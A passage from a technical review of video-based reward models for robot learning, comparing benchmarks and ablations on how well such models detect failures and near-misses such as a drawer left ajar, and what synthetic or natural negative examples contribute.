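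A reward used for reinforcement learning has to meet a higher standard. The hypothetical drawer that scored 0.84 avoids false credit by 0.01, yet it receives almost as much reward as a typical success. Robometer did well on these tests, but when Luo and colleagues used it as the reward, wrong-drawer failures increased alongside successes.

A per-step reward must also respond when something goes wrong mid-attempt. Liang and colleagues identified 1,702 one-second steps in which the state of the task got worse. Only 15 followed an action that was completed without its intended effect, too few to judge that case separately. Another 54 followed a placement in the wrong location. General-purpose models shown the frames before and after each setback recognised between 4% and 35% of them. The models recognised drops and failed releases at a much higher rate than they reported setbacks in general.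 Unlike a drop, a wrong placement looks like progress unless the model checks it against the instruction. A drawer left ajar can also look like progress because nothing visibly moves in the wrong direction.

The failure detector described in *Robometer* flags an attempt if estimated progress falls sharply, stalls or moves backwards, and otherwise treats the attempt as successful. It can catch a spilled drink or a robot that gets stuck. But if the score rises smoothly until the gripper lets go of an almost closed drawer, and the recording then stops, there is no fall or long stall to detect, so the detector treats the failed attempt as successful.

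A drawer that shuts and springs open again should be easier to score, because the change is visible. Robometer detected 55% of the steps in which a robot lost earlier progress, but RoboReward detected none. RoboReward's success at selecting whole attempts is therefore weak evidence that it would withdraw a reward in time. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that tests of final outcomes and forward progress miss weaknesses that appear when models are also tested on failure and recovery.

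#### Noticing an error without calling it a failure

Sometimes a model describes a problem but doesn't label it a failure. *FLORA* (Leng, Man and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 40 recordings of two-armed robots, in which people had rated each half-second step as normal, suboptimal or a failure. The paper's own model, Flora-Rewarder, found 53.3% of the failure steps, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found none. In one recording, both models described a component falling, but only Flora-Rewarder labelled it a failure.

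GPT-6 Astra still detected some of the errors. When Leng and colleagues combined the suboptimal and failure steps into a single category of bad actions, its F1 score was 44.8, close to Flora-Rewarder's 47.7. Flora-Rewarder had learned from human labels of action quality, which may have taught it where the raters drew the line between a mistake and a failure. Its higher detection rate came with more false alarms, and it labelled about 11% of normal steps as failures. In a reward, such false alarms would penalise a robot for doing the task correctly.

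### FailBench

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tests only whether models can tell if a finished attempt succeeded. It contains 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, of which 1,176 failed. Three quarters of the failures happened naturally, and most of the rest were deliberate or constructed from successful recordings. The best of the 13 models tested, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing scores 0.5. That model dates from 2025, so models available in late 2026 may score higher.

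Accuracy depended heavily on what a model had to see in order to judge the outcome.

| Source | Attempts | Best model | Mean of all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFAC | Deliberate errors of grasp, position or orientation | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| PhAIL | Moving items between bins; most failures ran out of time | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| UR5-Fail | Picking, placing and pushing objects on a table | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| RH20T | Many everyday tasks with a person steering the robot | 0.71 | 0.57 |
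| REASSEMBLE | Fitting and removing parts on an assembly board | 0.60 | 0.52 |

The assembly tasks most resemble the drawer left ajar, because a part can look correctly placed without being properly seated. On these tasks, most models did little better than guessing. Navasardyan and colleagues suggest that the models may have lacked knowledge of the particular board or struggled with small objects, so small placement errors may not be the only reason for the poor performance.

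Some of the easier sources contain few near-misses. The researchers left out clips graded 4 out of 5 in RoboReward's test set because their outcome was ambiguous. They also excluded partial successes from two other sources, and the failures they took from RoboArena had completed only about a quarter or half of the task. These choices make the success labels more reliable but remove many of the cases in which a reward would have to distinguish an almost finished task from a finished one. The average of 0.77 may therefore overstate how well the rewards handle near-misses.

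#### A lean towards success

Navasardyan and colleagues read the written reasoning of Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open model they tested, and found that it tended to judge attempts successful when the evidence was ambiguous. In one case, the reasoning mentioned that a toy might be in a drawer or only at its opening, but the model judged the attempt successful without settling the question. In another, it counted a bolt as inserted though the robot had only carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. The researchers looked at only a small share of the errors, without a fixed procedure, and say that their observations are not statistical evidence.

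Other models make similar mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a robot told to put a toy monkey on a towel. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave the attempt 5 out of 5, although the last frame shows the monkey held above the towel. *SOLE-R1* (2026) lists three recurring errors in the models it tested, one of which is giving moderate scores when objects are close or aligned but the task is incomplete. Gemini Robotics-ER also scored a successful attempt too low, giving 2 out of 5 to a robot that had pulled a drawer open.

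Models don't always lean towards success. Two of FailBench's specialised detectors called almost everything a failure. One of them, RoboFAC-7B, caught all 30 failures in the RoboFAC sample but also rejected 28 of the 30 successes. In RRM-Bench-1K, one video shows a robot successfully putting a bottle opener in a drawer. Claude Opus 5.5 gave it a final score of 1.00 from the front camera but 0.04 from a wrist camera, because the wrist camera couldn't see the placement.

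A model's progress judgments also depend on the question it is given. Liang and colleagues tested general-purpose models on 22 videos that showed nothing relevant to the task. When asked to compare two successive moments, six of the seven models reported progress between 55% and 99% of the time. But the instructions allowed only "closer" or "further", so a model couldn't report no change or uncertainty. When the same models rated the whole sequence, their scores stayed almost constant.

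#### Specialised training and a closer view

Training a model specifically to detect robot failures did not make it more reliable across FailBench. Navasardyan and colleagues compared five specialised detectors with the general-purpose models they were built from. All five detectors scored lower, though two of the differences were negligible. RoboReward-8B, trained partly on truncated clips and changed instructions, scored 0.619, compared with 0.675 for its original model. A detector may learn the particular errors in its training data and miss others. Guardian, for example, beat its original model on the two sources closest to its training data but scored lower on the other eleven, at 0.596 against 0.639.

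A closer view of the relevant object improved Gemini 3 Flash's judgements somewhat. The researchers had the model draw a box around the part of the picture that would show the outcome, without telling it the outcome, and then judge only that part. Its mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. The cropped view corrected 223 judgements but introduced 160 new errors. On one set of simulated tasks accuracy rose from 0.69 to 0.80, but on the assembly tasks it rose only from 0.57 to 0.59.

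## Experiments that add failures or change where clips end

The models in the two benchmarks differ in size, starting network and amount of data, as well as in which failures their training data includes. Ablations remove many of these differences, because researchers retrain the same model with one ingredient left out each time and measure what changes. Most of the relevant ablations use robot recordings, so they test the effect of success-only data in general, and only indirectly the effect of Ego4D or EPIC-KITCHENS.

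These experiments usually add a type of negative example. In the drawer task, the case that matters most is a drawer left ajar after the hand or gripper has gone, because successful clips never show it. Only some types of negative example include this case.

| Negative example | What it would show in the drawer task | Decisive case? |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated clip | An open drawer with the gripper still pushing it | No |
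| Rewound clip | The gripper closes the drawer, then the video runs backwards and the drawer opens | No |
| Relabelled instruction | A properly closed drawer, paired with "close the cupboard" | Rarely |
| Perturbed replay | A successful movement, repeated with altered actions | Yes, if the arm finishes its movement and the drawer doesn't close |
| Natural failure | Whatever went wrong | Sometimes |

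### Relabelled instructions and truncated clips

The training data in *RoboReward* start with successful demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, which pools recordings from many robot laboratories. The researchers scored each demonstration 5, on a scale where 1 means no relevant change and 4 means one minor requirement is missing. They added recordings from RoboArena, a project in which people at several sites run robot policies and score how far each attempt got. RoboArena contains natural failures, but all from one type of robot.

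The researchers then made negative examples from the successful demonstrations. Instruction relabelling keeps the video and changes the instruction. In one example, a robot puts a pepper in a pot on a stove. The same video shows partial progress if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and none if it is to clean the pot. One AI model describes the video and plans an instruction for each score from 1 to 4, a second model writes the instructions, and the first model checks them and rejects inconsistent sets. To make truncated clips, the researchers cut each demonstration at several points, kept its instruction and assigned lower scores. A model checked these scores too.

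They trained a four-billion-parameter model on three versions of the data. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and the correct score, so lower is better. The first row shows the model before this training.

| Training data | Error, whole test | Error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| RoboArena and successful demonstrations | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, plus relabelled instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
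| The same, plus relabelled instructions and truncated clips | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Without the synthetic negatives, training left the model worse on the whole test than it was before. A shortcut could explain this. Every demonstration from Open X-Embodiment scored 5, and only RoboArena recordings scored lower. A model could therefore fit the data well by recognising the RoboArena robot and giving almost everything else a 5. It would still do well on RoboArena, as this model did, but badly on failures involving other robots. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but the result is good evidence that success-only data can damage a reward model even when the training set contains failures from another source.

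The improvement from 1.450 to 0.845 is less informative about near-misses because the test examples from Open X-Embodiment include relabelled and truncated clips from the same procedure, although a person checked each one. The model therefore improved on the kinds of negative it had trained on. On RoboArena, where the failures are natural, adding the synthetic negatives increased the error slightly, by 0.009. But all three versions of the training data included RoboArena recordings, so synthetic negatives might still help with natural failures when a researcher has none to train on.

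The ablation also does not show the value of truncation alone, because the researchers did not train a version with truncated clips but without relabelled instructions. Removing the negatives makes the training set smaller, and the comparison does not correct for this.

#### What these negatives do to the end-of-clip cue

Instruction relabelling weakens the cue. A video that ends with the gripper withdrawn now appears with scores from 1 to 5, depending on the instruction, so a model can't predict the score from the gripper alone. The prompt for planning the instructions also bans phrases such as "release the gripper" for scores 2 to 4, so that the gripper's position doesn't determine those scores.

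A model can tell relabelled failures from successes by checking whether the robot handled the object in the instruction and took it to the right place. A drawer left ajar passes that check. To create a near-miss like this by relabelling, a researcher would need a video in which the robot does only part of what the new instruction asks. For example, a video of a robot correctly following the instruction to push a drawer halfway in becomes a near-miss when paired with "close the drawer". The scoring scheme allows such pairs, but they require demonstrations with a partial goal.

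Truncated clips partly restore the withdrawn gripper as a cue for success, because many of them end while the gripper is still working and all have low scores. A model trained on both kinds of negative could learn that a high score requires both the right object and a withdrawn gripper. Like the earlier rule "drawer shut and hand gone", this would score a robot too low if it closed the drawer but left its gripper there.

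#### Use on a real robot

The larger eight-billion-parameter version, trained on the full data, worked as a reward for a real robot arm. The researchers trained each policy for 6,000 steps and then tested it 20 times.

| Reward used in practice | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
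| A person's judgement | 75% | 90% |

These results show that a reward trained largely on synthetic negatives can be useful, but not how much the negatives contributed, because no robot practised with a reward trained without them.

### Comparing attempts, rewinding and adding failures

Failed attempts are awkward to use in training because nobody knows what progress score each frame should get. A robot might lift a cup, drop it and pick it up again. *Robometer* avoids the problem by having its model compare two attempts. The model receives an instruction and two videos, and estimates the probability $P$ that the first video fulfils the instruction better. The loss is

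$$\mathcal{L}_{\rm pref}=-\big[y\log P+(1-y)\log(1-P)\big]$$

where $y$ is 1 if the first video is better and 0 if the second is. A failed attempt then needs no frame-by-frame labels, only the information that it is worse than a success. The model also learns to predict progress from the timing of frames in successful recordings, as many earlier methods do.

Even without failed attempts, the researchers can use successful recordings to pair a video of the instructed task with one of another task, or a normal video with a rewound one. ReWiND, a 2025 method by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, had already used rewinding to imitate failed attempts. In Robometer's version, the video may play forwards to some point and then backwards, and the progress labels fall during the backward part.

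The researchers tested the comparisons and the failed attempts separately. In one set of experiments, they trained on 1,709 successful demonstrations from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, then added 1,929 failed attempts. They tested the model on LIBERO tasks that were not in its training data. In the other set, they trained on their full collection of over a million recordings, with and without the failed attempts, and tested on new recordings of real robots.

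The ranking score in the table is Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs a model orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. The separation is the average difference between the final rewards of successful and failed attempts, where rewards run from 0 to 1.

| Training | Ranking, LIBERO | Separation, LIBERO | Ranking, real robots | Separation, real robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in successful recordings | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
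| The same, plus comparisons without failed attempts | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| The same, plus failed attempts | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

If there are no ties, the three ranking scores for real robots mean that the model ordered about 66%, 77% and 82% of pairs correctly. Comparisons alone therefore improved the ranking on real robots more than failed attempts did. This suggests that a model can learn something about failure without recorded failures, though adding failed attempts clearly improved the results further in both tests.

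The usual check of whether rewards rise over a successful video would have missed nearly all of this. On real robots, the correlation between reward and time was 0.93, 0.95 and 0.94 for the three versions.

The gain on LIBERO may be larger because the model trained on the same kind of failure that appeared in the test. The researchers produced failures for both the training and test tasks by replaying successful demonstrations with random noise added to every action. These replays may also contain many near-misses, since an arm that roughly follows a successful movement can finish in about the right place without grasping the object.

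#### A simulated robot closes a drawer

The researchers also trained policies with the three LIBERO rewards on two unseen tasks, closing the top drawer of a cabinet and closing a microwave. They ran each combination of reward and task five times. On both tasks, the policy learned faster with the reward whose training data included failed attempts than with either of the others.

The human-video experiments lack this comparison, although the rewards here were learned from simulated robot demonstrations. The same type of robot was used in training and in use, so the embodiment gap can't account for the difference. However, adding the failures also more than doubled the number of recordings. The researchers chose tasks that a robot eventually masters even with a plain reward for success, so the experiment measures how fast the robot learns, not whether a faulty reward leads to a faulty final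 policy.

#### Which negatives mattered most

Another ablation removed one type of comparison at a time from the complete method.

| Type of pair removed | Ranking, LIBERO | Ranking, real robots | Separation, real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.919 | 0.643 | 0.320 |
| Different tasks | 0.903 | 0.560 | 0.260 |
| Attempts of different quality | 0.890 | 0.585 | 0.235 |
| Normal and rewound video | 0.815 | 0.480 | 0.150 |

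Removing rewound video hurt performance the most, which is surprising because rewound video adds no new combination of drawer and hand. It probably helps because it counters a different shortcut. In successful recordings, a model can predict progress by estimating how much time has passed. Rewound video breaks the link between time and progress because its later frames have lower labels. The model then has to use the objects or the arm, which should help with attempts that stall or lose progress.

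The test does not score near-misses separately, so it is unclear whether rewinding also helps with them. A model could fit both normal and rewound video by giving high scores to views with the gripper withdrawn. When the video runs backwards, the gripper returns before the drawer opens, so views with the gripper withdrawn still have the highest progress label.

Leaving out recordings of real failed attempts lowered the LIBERO ranking score from 0.92 to 0.74, while a second ablation that left out pairs of different quality lowered it only to 0.89. The failed recordings may have stayed in other pairs in the second ablation. Whether or not they did, the smaller drop should not be read as the full value of failures.

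Failures did not help a model that lacked suitable pretraining. The researchers enlarged ReWiND's network to 500 million parameters and trained it on the LIBERO data with failures included. Its ranking score on the unseen LIBERO tasks was −0.14, slightly worse than random, while the pretrained model reached 0.63 without comparisons or failures. The pretrained model was also about eight times larger, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the result fits the argument that a reward model needs to represent the relevant state of an object before it can learn from labels to use that state.

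### Failures as examples in a prompt

Tian and colleagues tested whether information about failures helps a model without retraining it. They first measured how often three reward models ranked RoboArena attempts as people did. ReWiND was trained on expert demonstrations and altered versions of them. GVL prompts a general-purpose model, here GPT-5, to estimate progress from video frames. Robo-Dopamine is a general-purpose model further trained on progress labels.

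All three did reasonably well on tasks that involved picking up and placing objects, putting 72% to 77% of pairs in the right order. Accuracy fell to the low or mid 60s for turning objects and pouring, and to between 52% and 62% for using tools, where guessing would give 50%. The harder tasks have more ways to make visible progress and still do the job badly. In one recording, a robot pouring nuts spilled some outside the plate while the rewards from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

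Tian and colleagues then gave GVL three kinds of information about typical failures at each task:

- A written summary, based on comments by the people who had judged the attempts, made little difference.
- The summary with images from failed attempts improved accuracy by about 8% on picking, placing, pushing and pulling, but not on the hardest tasks.
- The summary and images with a reward for each moment of a failed attempt improved accuracy by about 10% even on pouring and tool use.

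Nobody had labelled the rewards for each moment by hand, so the researchers had GVL score a pair of attempts ten times and kept a set of scores that matched the human judge's choice of the better attempt. They then used the worse attempt's scores as the example.

The difference between text and images matters when choosing a remedy. GVL gained little from written warnings of the kind that say a robot may leave a drawer ajar. It evidently had trouble linking the description to what such a failure looks like from a particular camera. GVL was using GPT-5, and newer models may make better use of text.

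The experiment also gave GVL a lot of help, since the examples showed failures at the same tasks used in the test. The result is evidence that relevant failures help, but it does not show that a general collection of failures would improve scoring on a new task. The examples were also in the prompt, so the experiment did not measure how much a model would gain from training on them.

### Policy failures and perturbed replays

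Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, compared two sources of failures, using the same number from each. They studied world models rather than rewards, but the results are relevant here because one of their models also predicts a value for the outcome. That model judges planned actions, not a finished video.

The first source of failures was a robot policy that failed at the task on its own. For the second, the researchers took successful demonstrations and altered the actions from some point onwards. For example, they made the gripper close too weakly, open too early or overshoot the object, and varied the severity. They ran each altered sequence in simulation to check whether it failed, since many still succeeded.

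Xu and colleagues trained one model on 140 policy failures and another on 140 failed perturbed replays. Both models also trained on the same 580 successful perturbed replays, for the same number of steps. The test used 484 other failed perturbed replays, each paired with its successful counterpart.

| Failures added | Failures valued above 0.5 | Average value of failures | Average value of successes | Gap |
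|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| 140 policy failures | 66.9% | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| 140 perturbed failures | 46.9% | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

Adding the policy failures lowered the model's values for successes and failures alike, while adding the perturbed failures lowered its values for failures and left those for successes almost unchanged. Lowering the reward for every outcome is of little use, because a robot in training responds to the differences in reward between outcomes.

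A plausible advantage of perturbed replays is that a failure and a success share the same scene and the same actions up to the change, so little besides the change can distinguish them. This resembles Winston's ideal near-miss. Opening the gripper too early while keeping the arm on its original path can also produce the decisive case, in which the arm ends where it would after a success but has not delivered the object.

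But the test favoured this method because all the test failures were perturbed replays too. The two sets of failures also differed in type and timing. Xu and colleagues say the shared beginning may not be the only reason for the difference, and that the result does not show that policy failures are ineffective in general. A fairer test would also score both models on natural failures.

Other versions of the experiment show that the labels and the successful replays matter. When the researchers labelled every perturbed replay as a failure, including the 580 successes, the model's value for successful actions fell to 0.147. The gap between successes and failures was 0.103, compared with 0.282 for the main model in that set of experiments, which had correct labels. Rank2Reward and PROGRESSOR risk a similar error when they treat a robot's successful attempts as negatives. Training more often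 on the failures already in the original data barely helped, and the model still gave 78.3% of the test failures a value above 0.5.

Xu and colleagues trained a video-prediction model on 90 failed and 24 successful replays from a real robot arm that moved a cup. They then checked whether its predictions for failing action sequences looked more like a recorded success or a recorded failure. Ten of 30 predictions looked more like a success, compared with 27 of 30 for a baseline trained for the same number of steps on only unaltered successful demonstrations. In the first half of the test, adding only the successful replays to the baseline's data did not reduce the number of predictions that looked like successes, so the failed replays were necessary there.

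### Human video with failures

A few projects connect failures with human video more directly. Adapt2Reward (2024) is an early example of repairing a reward learned from human video with robot failures. It uses the failures to adapt a model of human actions trained on Something-Something. It represents them with failure prompts, which are extra inputs learned during training.

If all the successes show human hands and all the failures show robot grippers, a model can tell them apart without checking whether the drawer is closed. Using human failures as well would remove this shortcut. Liang and colleagues mention EgoRecovery, a collection of human video that records recovery from errors. Recoveries are promising because one recording can contain both the near-miss and the success. For example, someone might try to close a drawer, let go, notice that it is still ajar and push it again. Before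 the final push, the video shows the drawer ajar with no hand on it, a view that ordinary successful clips lack.

The labels would still matter, because a method that assigns progress by time alone gives the ajar drawer a high score for appearing near the end. To prevent this, an annotator would have to mark the ajar drawer as unfinished or rank it below the later view of the closed drawer.

### Moving the end of the clip

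None of these experiments changes only where successful clips end. *RoboReward* comes closest by ending the same recordings earlier, but it also relabels the shortened clips and adds them to the originals. Moltisanti and colleagues did change only the boundaries, but their models classified actions rather than produced rewards.

*Robometer* corrects for recordings that end late. Its researchers found that most operators of the robots in its data stop recording after the arm has returned partly or fully to its neutral position. For each data source, the researchers watched ten recordings, marked the frame in which each task was complete, and chose a cutoff by which nine of the ten were complete. They treat the task as finished in every frame after the cutoff. The cutoffs are usually at 80% to 95% of a recording's length, but one is as low as 70%.

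The effect depends on how well the cutoff fits each recording. One example is the 40-frame clip in which the drawer shuts at frame 30 and the hand is gone by frame 38, assuming the progress labels rise evenly up to the cutoff.

| Cutoff | Just shut, hand on it (frame 30) | Hand gone (frame 38) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the clip (frame 40) | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 95% (frame 38) | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 75% (frame 30) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

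An accurate cutoff removes the extra reward for withdrawing the hand. Unlike trimming, it also keeps the footage of the hand leaving, with the label held at 1, so the model learns to give a closed drawer the full score whether or not a hand is in view. This provides the varied successes that a training set needs without extra filming, but the set still has no examples of a drawer left ajar.

A single cutoff for a whole source will rarely be accurate for every clip. The researchers chose a late cutoff so that few unfinished tasks would count as complete. In most recordings, the task is therefore finished some time before the cutoff, and part of the reward for returning the arm remains.

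They also left frames close to completion out of the training data for the model's success detector, because such frames are often ambiguous. This avoids wrong labels but also removes examples of almost finished tasks. As a result, the detector may never learn to reject a frame that shows a drawer two centimetres open.

Where endings varied too much for a cutoff, the researchers used the recordings only for comparisons. They did this with EPIC-KITCHENS because they considered its end times and descriptions noisy. They report that such sources make predictions of progress and success less accurate. Their report is useful evidence that clip boundaries cause problems in practice, but the ablations above don't vary the cutoffs, so they don't show how large the problem is.

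The length of a recording can also reveal whether the attempt succeeded, for instance if failed attempts run until time is up. To keep the model from using length to decide which attempt was better, the researchers reduced every video to eight frames, often taken from only part of the recording.

A direct test would take fairly little work, since marking the cutoff for one source took about two minutes. A researcher could train the same model on the same successful recordings with labels that reach 1 at completion, at the end of the recording, or at a random point between them. Each trained version would then score a shut drawer and an ajar drawer, with and without the gripper in place. If models trained on late labels learn to treat a withdrawn gripper as a sign of success, the score for a shut drawer with the gripper still on it should be lower the later the labels reach 1.

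### What the remedies cost

Rewinding and truncation need no new recordings and almost no labour. Checking the scores of truncated clips with another model takes some extra computing. Relabelling instructions takes more, because several models have to analyse each video, write instructions and check them. *RoboReward* describes its relabelling procedure as too slow to run while a robot practises, and instead uses it once to make training data for a smaller model.

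Perturbed replays need a simulator or a robot that can repeat a demonstration, and someone has to check each outcome. The correction can also make a model too strict. In the main LIBERO experiment by Xu and colleagues, the share of successful replays that the model valued at 0.5 or less rose from 31% to 38%. Used as a reward, such a model would more often give low rewards to a robot that had completed its task.

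Natural failures take the most work to collect if a laboratory has to produce them deliberately. Producing them takes time and risks damage, and Tian and colleagues point out that people also have to reset the scene and match the starting conditions. Saving the failures that already occur during ordinary testing would take less work, but they still need reliable labels. *Robometer* reports that filtering a collection of robot attempts with automatic success labels removed 45% of the recordings because of wrong labels, impossible tasks and similar faults.

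These costs are the main argument for synthetic negatives. RoboArena's natural failures cover only one type of robot, whereas a researcher can rewind or relabel recordings of any robot. Simulation can also produce failures that would be dangerous or expensive in reality, such as spilling boiling water. Tian and colleagues therefore want more simulated failures, but to complement real ones. They propose using real failures to improve a simulator, which then generates more varied failures for training the reward.

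Synthetic failures may contain shortcuts of their own. Liang and colleagues warn that a model can learn to recognise the artefacts of a perturbation instead of the failure. For example, if every perturbed replay contains a slight jerk at the moment of the change, a model could learn to reject replays with the jerk and still accept one in which a smooth movement leaves a drawer ajar. Including perturbed replays that succeed guards against this, because the jerk then appears with both outcomes. It also makes the training set more work to build, since someone has to run and check the successes too.
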